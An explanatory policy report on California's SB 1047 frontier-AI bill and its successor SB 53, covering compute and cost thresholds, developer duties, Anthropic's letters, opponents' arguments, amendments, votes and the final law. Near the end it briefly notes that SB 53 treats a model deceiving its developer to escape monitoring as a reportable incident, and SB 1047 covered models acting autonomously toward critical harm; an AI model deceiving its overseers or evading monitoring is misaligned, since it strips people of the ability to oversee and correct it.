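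Apart from inflation adjustments from 2026, only the legislature could change the dollar amounts. This limited what the agency could achieve by lowering the compute threshold. If the agency had chosen 10^25, for example, the bill would still have exempted every new model that cost less than $100 million to train.

### What developers would have had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. A shutdown had to stop the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that others had downloaded.

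The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harms, what precautions it would take and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and put senior staff in charge of carrying it out.

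Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, whereas the committee had planned in June for audits to begin in 2028. A senior executive would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model acting on its own in a way that made a critical harm more likely.

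Employees could report violations to the attorney general or the labor commissioner without retaliation. They could also report a dangerous model that the bill did not cover. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, and find out whether the customer planned to train one.

The attorney general would have enforced these requirements in court. If a developer's violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. These sums are small compared with the $500 million of damage in the bill's definition of critical harm, but a court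 could also award punitive damages and compensation for victims' losses.

### The supporters' argument

Wiener presented the bill as a chance to apply "hard lessons learned over the last decade" about letting a new technology grow before anyone had assessed its risks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI, also supported it.

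Supporters of the bill began with the danger of an AI catastrophe. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had joined Hinton and Bengio in signing a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody had shown that a model could cause such a catastrophe, and the Assembly committee wrote that the models to be regulated were "not yet known to exist". Supporters thought this was the right time to act. The committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which warned that rules would almost certainly come too late if legislators waited for concrete harm.

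Supporters also doubted that companies would restrain themselves. The committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who wrote that these companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the campaign website, noted that many leading developers already tested their models and had promised the White House that they would continue. A law would hold them to these promises and require the same testing from competitors that had promised nothing.

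Supporters answered the objection about cost by arguing that the best-known developers were already doing most of the required work, so the additional burden on them would be modest. The committee called basic risk assessment "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. But supporters tended to understate the difference between a voluntary policy, which a company can revise whenever it likes, and a policy under SB 1047, which it would have had to defend to auditors and possibly in court.

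Supporters relied on both the 10^26 and $100 million thresholds to argue that the bill would not burden start-ups. They argued that a company that can spend $100 million on the computing for one model can also afford to test it. The campaign website said that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have few or no new duties. Companies that built applications on someone else's model would also have had few or no new duties. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had read the whole bill, made this his main point in *Guide to SB 1047* and concluded that the bill was the best "light-touch" one anyone was likely to get.

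The claim is accurate for direct duties, since none of the European start-ups' 2023 models would have come close to either threshold. But the tests measured spending on a model, not a company's age, staff or income. Anthropic, which the press still called a start-up, expected the bill to cover it. The thresholds also did not address indirect effects. One of the opponents' main concerns was that a large developer might stop releasing models that smaller companies relied on.

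Elon Musk endorsed the bill in late August, even though his company xAI trained large models and might soon have been subject to it. His endorsement was consistent with an open letter he had signed in 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

### Anthropic's letter of July

Anthropic was the large developer most open to the bill, but it did not support the early-summer version. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes.

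Anthropic agreed with what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that developers should have a safety protocol, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work. The company had already applied its own version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to two major product launches, and considered it a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on a model. This is some of the best evidence for the supporters' claim about costs because Anthropic would have had to comply with the bill, although its experience was with rules it had chosen for itself.

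Anthropic mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Under the July text, the state could have sued a developer for large penalties just because its protocol was inadequate. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what an adequate protocol was. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own, and they still found many ambiguities in it at the first product launch. Anthropic warned that a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models might choose the wrong precautions and make them compulsory.

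Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would decide what to put in their protocols, and the state would initially check only that they published them and told the truth about them. If a poor protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer cannot realistically prevent a terrorist from using its product in an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help with one.

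This approach uses developers' knowledge and avoids freezing immature methods into law. But liability only deters a company that expects to be able to pay. A disaster with mass casualties could cost far more than a developer is worth, and damages beyond that amount add no deterrence. The approach also conflicts with supporters' view that acting after the harm is too late.

### The August amendments

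The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. A comparison of the July letter with the final text shows that Anthropic got roughly half of what it had asked for:

| Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Division abolished; some powers moved to the Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
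| Limit enforcement before harm | Penalties on developers for safety violations only after harm or an imminent threat; court orders still possible for any violation |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Adopted |
| Allow the state only to raise the thresholds | Agency could raise or lower the compute thresholds |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million added to the existing compute test |
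| Remove the rules on uniform pricing | Adopted |
| Remove the identity checks on cloud customers | Checks kept |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours kept |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Category kept |

The August text removed the division that would have overseen developers, but it required a new board to approve the agency's guidance, its rules for auditors and any change to the compute thresholds. Supporters and opponents were therefore only partly right to describe it as having no new regulator. The June version had already included a five-member board.

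The final bill was milder on penalties than Anthropic's proposal in one respect. Anthropic had accepted that the state should be able to act immediately against a developer that failed to publish a protocol. Under the final text, the attorney general could ask a court to order publication but could fine the developer only if the failure had caused harm or an imminent threat.

The standard of care also changed. The June version required a protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which critics feared amounted to a guarantee. The final text required "reasonable care", the familiar negligence standard of taking the precautions a sensible person would take. A court would have considered how good the protocol was, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. Supporters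 argued that AI companies already owed this duty under existing law. If so, the bill's main additions were the written protocol and the audits, which would have made it much easier to show that a company had been careless.

The amendments also removed the threat of prosecution for perjury over false statements to the state.

### Anthropic's letter of August

Anthropic sent its second letter, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Governor Newsom on 21 August. Anthropic (2024) placed the new text "halfway between" the original bill and its own proposal. It believed the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain, and it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

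The letter gave three reasons to support the bill. Some companies had not adopted a safety protocol, and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. Linking liability to the quality of the protocol would reward developers who took it seriously. It would also push companies to invest in safety research, where much of the necessary science did not yet exist. Anthropic expected serious misuse of AI to become possible within one to three years. It would have preferred a federal law but doubted that Congress would act in time.

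Anthropic remained cautious because much depended on how officials would use their powers. The Government Operations Agency's guidance was advisory, but its rules for auditors were binding, and auditors had to assess whether a company had taken "reasonable care". Anthropic worried that the agency could use the audits to impose the detailed requirements that legislators had just removed. The attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm occurred. Anthropic thought these burdens would be manageable "if the executive branch takes a judicious approach to implementation".

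Anthropic did not object to the thresholds. It acknowledged the long debate about them but thought the bill would clearly affect large developers and mostly exempt small ones. It blamed much of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who it believed had realised too late how much resistance unnecessary rules would provoke.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. This was harsher than its letter to Newsom, which had praised the bill for letting companies decide the details of their protocols.

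### The votes

The bill moved easily through the legislature until August. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, with seven senators not voting, and two Assembly committees approved it 8 to 0 and 9 to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*.

On 28 August the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16. The roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists Wicks among the 48 in favour. The Senate agreed to the amendments the next day by 30 votes to 9. Eight more senators voted against the bill than in May, although it had become milder in most respects.

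Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority, which is 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The Senate vote would have been enough, but the Assembly vote was six short.

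## The case against SB 1047: investors, Meta, Google and OpenAI

Opponents of SB 1047 argued, often in the same letter, that the threshold was badly drawn, that the duties above it were wrong, and that a state should not regulate frontier models. Changing the threshold could have answered only the first objection. Several also attacked provisions that legislators had already removed or would amend in August, so some objections that were fair in May were out of date by July.

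### The threshold and start-ups

In June 2024, Y Combinator, a San Francisco incubator that funds very young companies, organised a letter against the bill that about 140 start-ups signed. According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, the signatories called the threshold "problematic" because AI was still changing and "specific metrics" might quickly become arbitrary. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which held investments in nearly 100 AI developers, was also campaigning against the bill at the time.

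Senator Wiener replied to both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He rejected most of their claims but said he could understand the concern about a fixed compute threshold. He defended 10^26 operations as a clear way to exclude models that testers had already examined for highly hazardous capabilities, since no publicly released model had used that much compute. A regulator could revise the figure from 2027. He had also added the $100 million condition to avoid covering start-ups by accident.

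Jaikumar Ramaswamy, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, replied a month later. In his letter, he called the threshold "arbitrary and shifting" and argued that it would cover start-ups after all (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The version of the bill then in print was dated 3 July (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2024).

Ramaswamy claimed that even early-stage AI start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training. He pointed out that many had raised more than that from investors. But the bill counted only the computing cost of a single model, and a company that raises $150 million also has to pay its staff and usually trains more than one model. Wiener also overstated his case when he wrote that the bill did not apply to start-ups. It had no exemption for them, and would have covered any start-up that trained a model above both the computing-power and cost thresholds.

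Ramaswamy was right about fine-tuning. The July text covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. Wiener mentioned this rule in his letter, but he also wrote several times that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million. Legislators added the $10 million condition for fine-tuning in August.

But Ramaswamy also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Under the July text, as Foley & Lardner (2024) explain, a copy with small changes was a "covered model derivative". The original developer remained responsible for such copies, so a start-up that made small changes to someone else's model did not take on the developer's duties.

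Ramaswamy counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25, including Llama 3.1 405B, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. He used the wrong threshold, since that figure applied only to fine-tuning, and none of his three examples was covered. He was right that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which would take the largest developers past 10^26 within about a year, but the bill would not have covered small companies unless they also spent $100 million.

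He had a better argument about the regulator's power to change the thresholds, which he said had no "guardrails". Wiener had already said that the regulator would have to consider the latest science and consult industry, academics and open-source developers. But it could still have chosen a much lower threshold. Until the August amendments, that could have affected small companies that fine-tuned covered models.

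Ramaswamy also compared the bill to American export controls from the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. Those rules were based on a machine's speed, while the bill's threshold was a total number of operations. He gives an iPhone 14's speed as 15.8 trillion operations a second, at which the phone would take about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. He is right more broadly that fixed technical limits become outdated, and the bill's cost condition was meant to address that.

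His colleague Anjney Midha got the effect of technical progress backwards. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) called a fixed number of operations "completely flawed" because better algorithms would soon allow developers to match a model trained with 10^26 operations using far less compute. He concluded that the threshold would expand to cover many more models, but a model that needs less compute is more likely to stay below a fixed threshold.

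Midha's argument would have worked against the bill's earlier similar-performance clause, but legislators had removed that clause by June, when he gave his interview. In a May letter published by SIIA (2024), the software industry's association, the California Chamber of Commerce and nine other associations said the clause gave developers almost no certainty about which models it covered. The AI Alliance similarly complained of "undefined benchmarks" in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*.

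Midha also asked whether the $100 million included researchers' salaries, data or earlier training runs. The June text counted only computing costs, so salaries and data were excluded, but it was less clear about failed runs.

### Perjury and civil liability

The fiercest argument was over whether the bill could send developers to prison. Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill did require developers to certify their compliance to the state under penalty of perjury. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, noted in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California.

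Wiener called the claim "categorically false", since perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath and a wrong prediction made in good faith is not a crime. Ramaswamy conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about this, but argued that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgements about the size and likelihood of future harms, and might be prosecuted for leaving something out. He expected lawyers to tell them to list every imaginable risk, which would make the certificates less useful.

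Y Combinator's claim was therefore wrong, but the certificates created some legal risk for executives. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) described that risk more accurately when it warned of imprisonment for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities", which involves saying something false. The August amendments removed the perjury provision.

Wiener described civil liability less accurately than Ramaswamy did. Wiener wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer failed to test its model or take precautions "and if a catastrophe then occurs". But the July text also allowed penalties before any harm, as Anthropic complained three weeks later. The August amendments made Wiener's description roughly true for fines.

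Wiener also argued that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law. Ramaswamy replied that most software comes with a contract, which often prevents negligence claims for purely financial losses. That limits a business customer whose software fails, but someone injured in an attack on a power station has no contract with the developer. Ramaswamy made a stronger point when he listed what the bill added to existing law: safety protocols, annual reviews, outside audits, fines based on the cost of computing, and court orders to shut down or delete a model.

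He also considered the bill unnecessary because federal law already prohibits bioweapons and large cyberattacks. Those laws punish the attacker but do not require a developer to find out whether its model would help someone carry out such an attack.

Both investors preferred to leave responsibility with the attacker. The Y Combinator letter placed it on "those who abuse these tools", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer". Mistral had taken a similar position in Brussels.

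The investors also objected to the shutdown requirement, which Y Combinator feared would amount to a ban on open-source AI. Wiener said the requirement had never applied to copies outside the developer's control, but Ramaswamy found that the July text stated this limit only for derivatives. The final text matched Wiener's description.

### Meta and Google on the safety duties

Meta wrote to Wiener in June. *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a Politico newsletter, reported that this was the first time the company had spoken out on a state's AI regulation. Rob Sherman, a vice president responsible for privacy policy, wrote that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI and would make developers liable for situations they could not prevent. He feared this would discourage companies from releasing open models, which start-ups relied on.

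Sherman objected mainly that nobody had agreed on how to carry out the bill's duties. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes him as saying that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests it required. The bill let developers write their own testing procedures rather than setting a benchmark that models had to pass. But until August it also required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, and without accepted tests it was hard to know how much assurance was enough.

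Google predicted that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Google's formal position was milder. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that an Assembly analysis listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed.

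Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, sympathized with the bill's aim of making developers more accountable. But he told Goldman (*California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, 2024) that public bodies, charities and groups of researchers might also train covered models. The $100 million condition would exempt most of them, but it applied equally to publicly funded research projects and commercial products.

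Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, also thought the science was too immature. In a letter of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she objected that the bill required companies to follow guidance from industry and the federal standards institute, NIST, that did not yet exist. This objection was out of date, because Wiener had accepted the removal of "covered guidance" at a committee hearing in June, according to the CalMatters transcript. Supporters added in *Setting the Record Straight* that NIST had since published detailed guidance.

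Lofgren's other objections did not depend on that provision. She thought the bill concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored the well-documented problems of discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. Wiener answered this kind of criticism by saying that other California bills dealt with those problems. Lofgren also worried about open-source models, but she supported the bill's protection for whistleblowers and its plan for a public computing cluster.

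### State or federal law

OpenAI took no public position for most of the debate. On 21 August, the same day that Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with them, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. Kwon also feared that a "patchwork of state laws" would weaken the United States against China.

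The point about expertise was reasonable, since the August amendments added experts in these weapons to the bill's oversight board and California would have had to recruit them. But Kwon did not say which of the bill's duties he would accept in a federal law. He listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, which he said would back a federal safety institute, widen access to research computing and improve AI education. None would have required OpenAI to test a model. A supporter of SB 1047 asked in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* whether OpenAI would back an identical bill if federal agencies enforced it, which Kwon did not say in his letter.

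Wiener also said he would support federal legislation but did not expect Congress to pass any. Kwon had cited President Biden's executive order as evidence of federal progress, and Wiener pointed out that the Republican platform promised to repeal it. President Trump revoked the order five months after Kwon wrote.

The California Chamber of Commerce had used the federal argument since May, when its coalition asked the state to let NIST finish its work first. Its warning about conflicts with federal rules was plausible for definitions and audits, but it was a weak objection to the threshold because the bill had taken the 10^26 figure from federal policy.

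Opponents also disagreed with Wiener about whether companies could avoid the bill by leaving California. Y Combinator wrote that companies outside the state would not be subject to it. Wiener replied that the bill, like California's privacy law, would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever the developer was based. Ramaswamy found no such condition in the text. He argued that courts would presume the bill stopped at the state's borders, and that it would unconstitutionally burden trade between states. The first argument weakens the second, because a law that reaches only Californian companies burdens other states less.

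Ramaswamy cited technology job losses in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023 as evidence that companies would leave, but the figures do not show that regulation caused the losses. He and Lofgren also pointed out that Meta had withheld a new model from the EU because of its rules. This is better evidence that companies may withhold products than that they will relocate.

Several California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "ill informed". Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, issued a statement on 13 August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce later cited that statement and Lofgren's letter when it wrote to Newsom. Kwon reports that members of California's delegation took the "rare step" of urging Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. After the August amendments, Lofgren and other House Science Committee Democrats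 wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the tests and standards behind the bill were still significantly underdeveloped.

Not all of these politicians shared OpenAI's view that only the federal government should act. Lofgren mentioned her committee's jurisdiction over AI in her August letter to Wiener, but her objections would apply equally to a federal bill with the same duties. Wiener complained in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that some of her claims were inaccurate and that her office had not raised them with him before.

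### Academic critics

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, criticised the bill in *Fortune* in early August. According to a passage reproduced in *Andreessen Horowitz*, a wiki entry on the firm, Li had founded an AI start-up worth more than a billion dollars with the firm's backing, and neither her article nor the congressional statements mentioned this. Meta's Yann LeCun was another prominent critic.

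Andrew Ng, who founded Google's Brain research group and now runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups, told Goldman that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but SB 1047 was not. He preferred rules against harmful uses, such as fake pornography of real people. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that Chinese open-source models would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed.

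Their commercial interests do not make their arguments wrong, and some academic critics had weaker ties to the industry than these four. CalChamber (2024) reported that researchers from seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford signed a letter against the bill.

*Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely's critical account of the campaign, traces how later opponents cited earlier ones. Pelosi approvingly cited Li and the House members, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the House members. Some of the growing opposition therefore came from better-known people repeating the same few arguments.

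### How the opponents campaigned

Trade associations opposed the bill first, with Chamber of Progress (2024) writing to a Senate committee on 11 March. Start-ups and their investors became vocal only around June, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Y Combinator presented its letter as a "grassroots" effort by "Little Tech" that came together in less than 48 hours (*‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024)).

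Midha said founders felt "blindsided". Wiener had published an outline of the bill in September 2023, and Y Combinator, the incubator that spoke for founders, was among the first organisations he asked for comments. The incubator had known about the bill for months, though many founders may still have been unaware of it.

Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. On the firm's podcast, Midha asked listeners to call their Assembly members. Ghaffary (2024) reported that both investors and OpenAI also had registered lobbyists working on the bill. Five days before the Assembly vote, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies urged members to vote no in a *Floor Alert* (CalChamber, 2024). After the vote, opponents asked Newsom to veto the bill.

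According to Transformer, Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic either lobbied against the bill themselves or belonged to associations that did. Google, Meta and OpenAI stated objections in their own names. But membership of an association alone is poor evidence of a company's position. Anthropic belonged to TechNet, which signed the Chamber of Commerce's letter in May (The Nation, 2024), yet by late August Anthropic believed the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

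### How much of the opposition concerned 10^26

The main letters show that the compute threshold was a minor part of the dispute:

| Opponent | Threshold | Duties and liability | State legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Commerce coalition, May | Soon obsolete; size is not risk; similar-performance clause unclear | Vague and partly infeasible; penalties too harsh | Opposed; prefers federal rules |
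| Y Combinator and start-ups, June | Fixed metrics may become arbitrary | Opposed liability for misuse, the perjury provision and the shutdown requirement | Fears companies will leave |
| Meta, June | No known objection | No accepted tests; liability for what developers cannot prevent | No known objection |
| Andreessen Horowitz, August | Arbitrary, changeable and a burden on start-ups | Opposed liability, audits and the shutdown requirement | Calls the bill unconstitutional |
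| Lofgren, August | Not mentioned | Science too immature; open models at risk | Not opposed in principle |
| OpenAI, August | Not mentioned | No specific change requested | Opposed; wants federal law |

Only one of the seven objections Ramaswamy listed concerned the thresholds, and much of that objection was about cost and fine-tuning. None of these opponents proposed a higher threshold. Midha objected to both the cost condition and the compute threshold because they regulated models instead of their uses, so no figure would have satisfied him.

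The August amendments met several of the opponents' main complaints about duties and penalties. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz nevertheless remained critical, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, and the Chamber of Commerce's coalition insisted that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would probably have changed few of their minds, because at the rate training compute was growing, it would have delayed the same duties for the largest developers by only about twenty months.

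## How the 10^26 threshold became law in SB 53

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He then asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier AI. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but requires much less of developers whose models exceed it.

### What the governor's working group advised

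Three academics and policy experts led the group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had criticised SB 1047, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They circulated a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. It compares four things that a legal threshold could measure:

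| What the law measures | Example | The group's view |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Employees or revenue | Generally undesirable, because small companies can build powerful models |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Should not be used alone |
| The model's abilities and risks | Results of tests for help with cyberattacks | Promising, but it is unclear which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Promising, but developers may not have the information |

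The group also considered when a developer can know the figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute does well on all three, which is largely why legislators had chosen it.

But the group shared two common objections, that training compute doesn't reflect how people use a model and that better algorithms soon make any fixed threshold out of date. It also had doubts because of two newer trends. Developers were using more computation when a model answers questions, which training compute leaves out, and distillation and synthetic data were making the total harder to calculate. The group concluded that compute thresholds, "if used at all", might work best as a cheap first filter for developers who deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler had reached much the same conclusion in 2024.

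The report's advice on company size was less clear. It warned that ordinary measures such as head count could miss important developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and could catch large firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. But it also said that an exemption based on head count or revenue might be appropriate if legislators wanted to protect start-ups. Both supporters and opponents of SB 53 could therefore quote it.

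### From one test to two

The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 when it was mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the working group reported, Senator Wiener added duties for frontier developers on 8 July. The amended bill defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, without the $100 million cost test used in SB 1047.

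The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) considered this version on 16 July. It cited the working group's advice against relying on compute alone, and Wiener agreed to add a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million. Anthropic had mentioned that figure nine days earlier in its proposal for a transparency law.

The revenue test protected start-ups. Supporters of the bill had argued that 10^26 already covered only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars, but on Heim and Koessler's lower estimate, a well-funded start-up could afford such a training run. The test did not address the working group's concern that compute might fail to identify dangerous models, because a second condition that a developer must also meet cannot bring in models that the compute threshold misses.

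The committee strengthened the bill in other ways. Developers would have needed annual independent audits starting in 2030, a date chosen to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Fines would have reached $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that endangered lives. The 10^26 total would also include compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, much like the EU's cumulative count. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0.

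Wiener amended SB 53 again on 5 September. In a new analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The amendments removed the audits, cut the maximum fine to $1 million and raised the revenue test to $500 million, including affiliates' revenue.

SB 53 created two classes of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also meets the revenue test and has most of the duties under the law.

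The earlier version would have let the attorney general redefine who was covered, starting in 2027. Under the September text, the state's Department of Technology can only send the legislature recommended changes each year. The department may suggest tests based on a model's capabilities, as the working group wanted, but the 10^26 threshold stays in force until legislators pass another bill. SB 53 is less flexible than SB 1047, which would have let a regulator change the figure.

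The Senate agreed to the amended bill by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

### The duties that remained

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for and addresses catastrophic risks, protects its models' parameters from theft, and uses outside evaluators. The law sets no minimum standard for these practices, but the developer must follow what it has published. It can change the framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

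With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The summaries sent to the office are confidential, whereas the July version of the bill would have made the assessments public.

Frontier developers with less revenue have to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. But according to the committee's description, the civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so the state has little direct means of punishing a smaller one that fails to publish or report.

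The September amendments narrowed the definition of an incident. A developer must report the theft of a model's parameters only if it results in death or injury, whereas SB 1047 would have required a report of the theft alone. Someone who steals a model may not use it until much later, and the state would have no warning. SB 53 does cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

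| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute; separate rule for expensive fine-tuning | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage from certain attacks or autonomous crimes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
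| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, testing and safeguards | Published framework and reports on each model |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Not prohibited |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
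| Whistleblowers | Employees, including reports about models outside the bill | Employees responsible for critical safety risks; contractors excluded |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care; damages possible | No duty of care; liable for failing to publish, report or follow its own framework |
| Fines | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm required |

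SB 53 is milder than SB 1047 in almost every row. The exception is that the state can fine a large developer for failing to publish or follow its framework even if no one has been hurt. The final version of SB 1047 allowed only a court order in that case. But a $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that can receive one, so developers may worry more about the publicity than the money.

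### What companies asked for and what they got

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, writing in its support letter that the bill would formalise practices that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed. It warned that without the bill, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes. The bill would therefore have required little new work from Anthropic while preventing its competitors from doing less.

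The committee's September analysis lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz as neither supporters nor opponents. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking that California treat developers as compliant if they had joined the EU's code of practice or agreed to safety testing with a federal agency. SB 53 partly met this request. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's if they are at least as strict, but the EU code does not qualify.

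Meta called the law a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz welcomed the provisions for start-ups but still objected to a state regulating how developers build models, which had been its main complaint about SB 1047.

Trade associations did most of the public lobbying. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. Their July letter was long and specific, and he accepted much of it:

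| Request in July | Text in September |
|---|---|
| Base coverage on a model's risk, not the developer's size | Rejected; revenue test raised |
| Apply the duties only to frontier models | Adopted; models below 10^26 excluded |
| Limit the attorney general's power over the bill's scope | Power removed; the Department of Technology makes recommendations |
| Let developers use existing model cards as transparency reports | Adopted |
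| Exclude risks from information that is already public | Adopted |
| Leave contractors out of the definition of employee | Adopted |
| Punish false statements only if they are intentional | Partly; statements made reasonably and in good faith exempt |
| Allow more time to investigate incidents | 15 days kept; developers may amend their reports |
| Give companies 60 days to correct a violation | Rejected |

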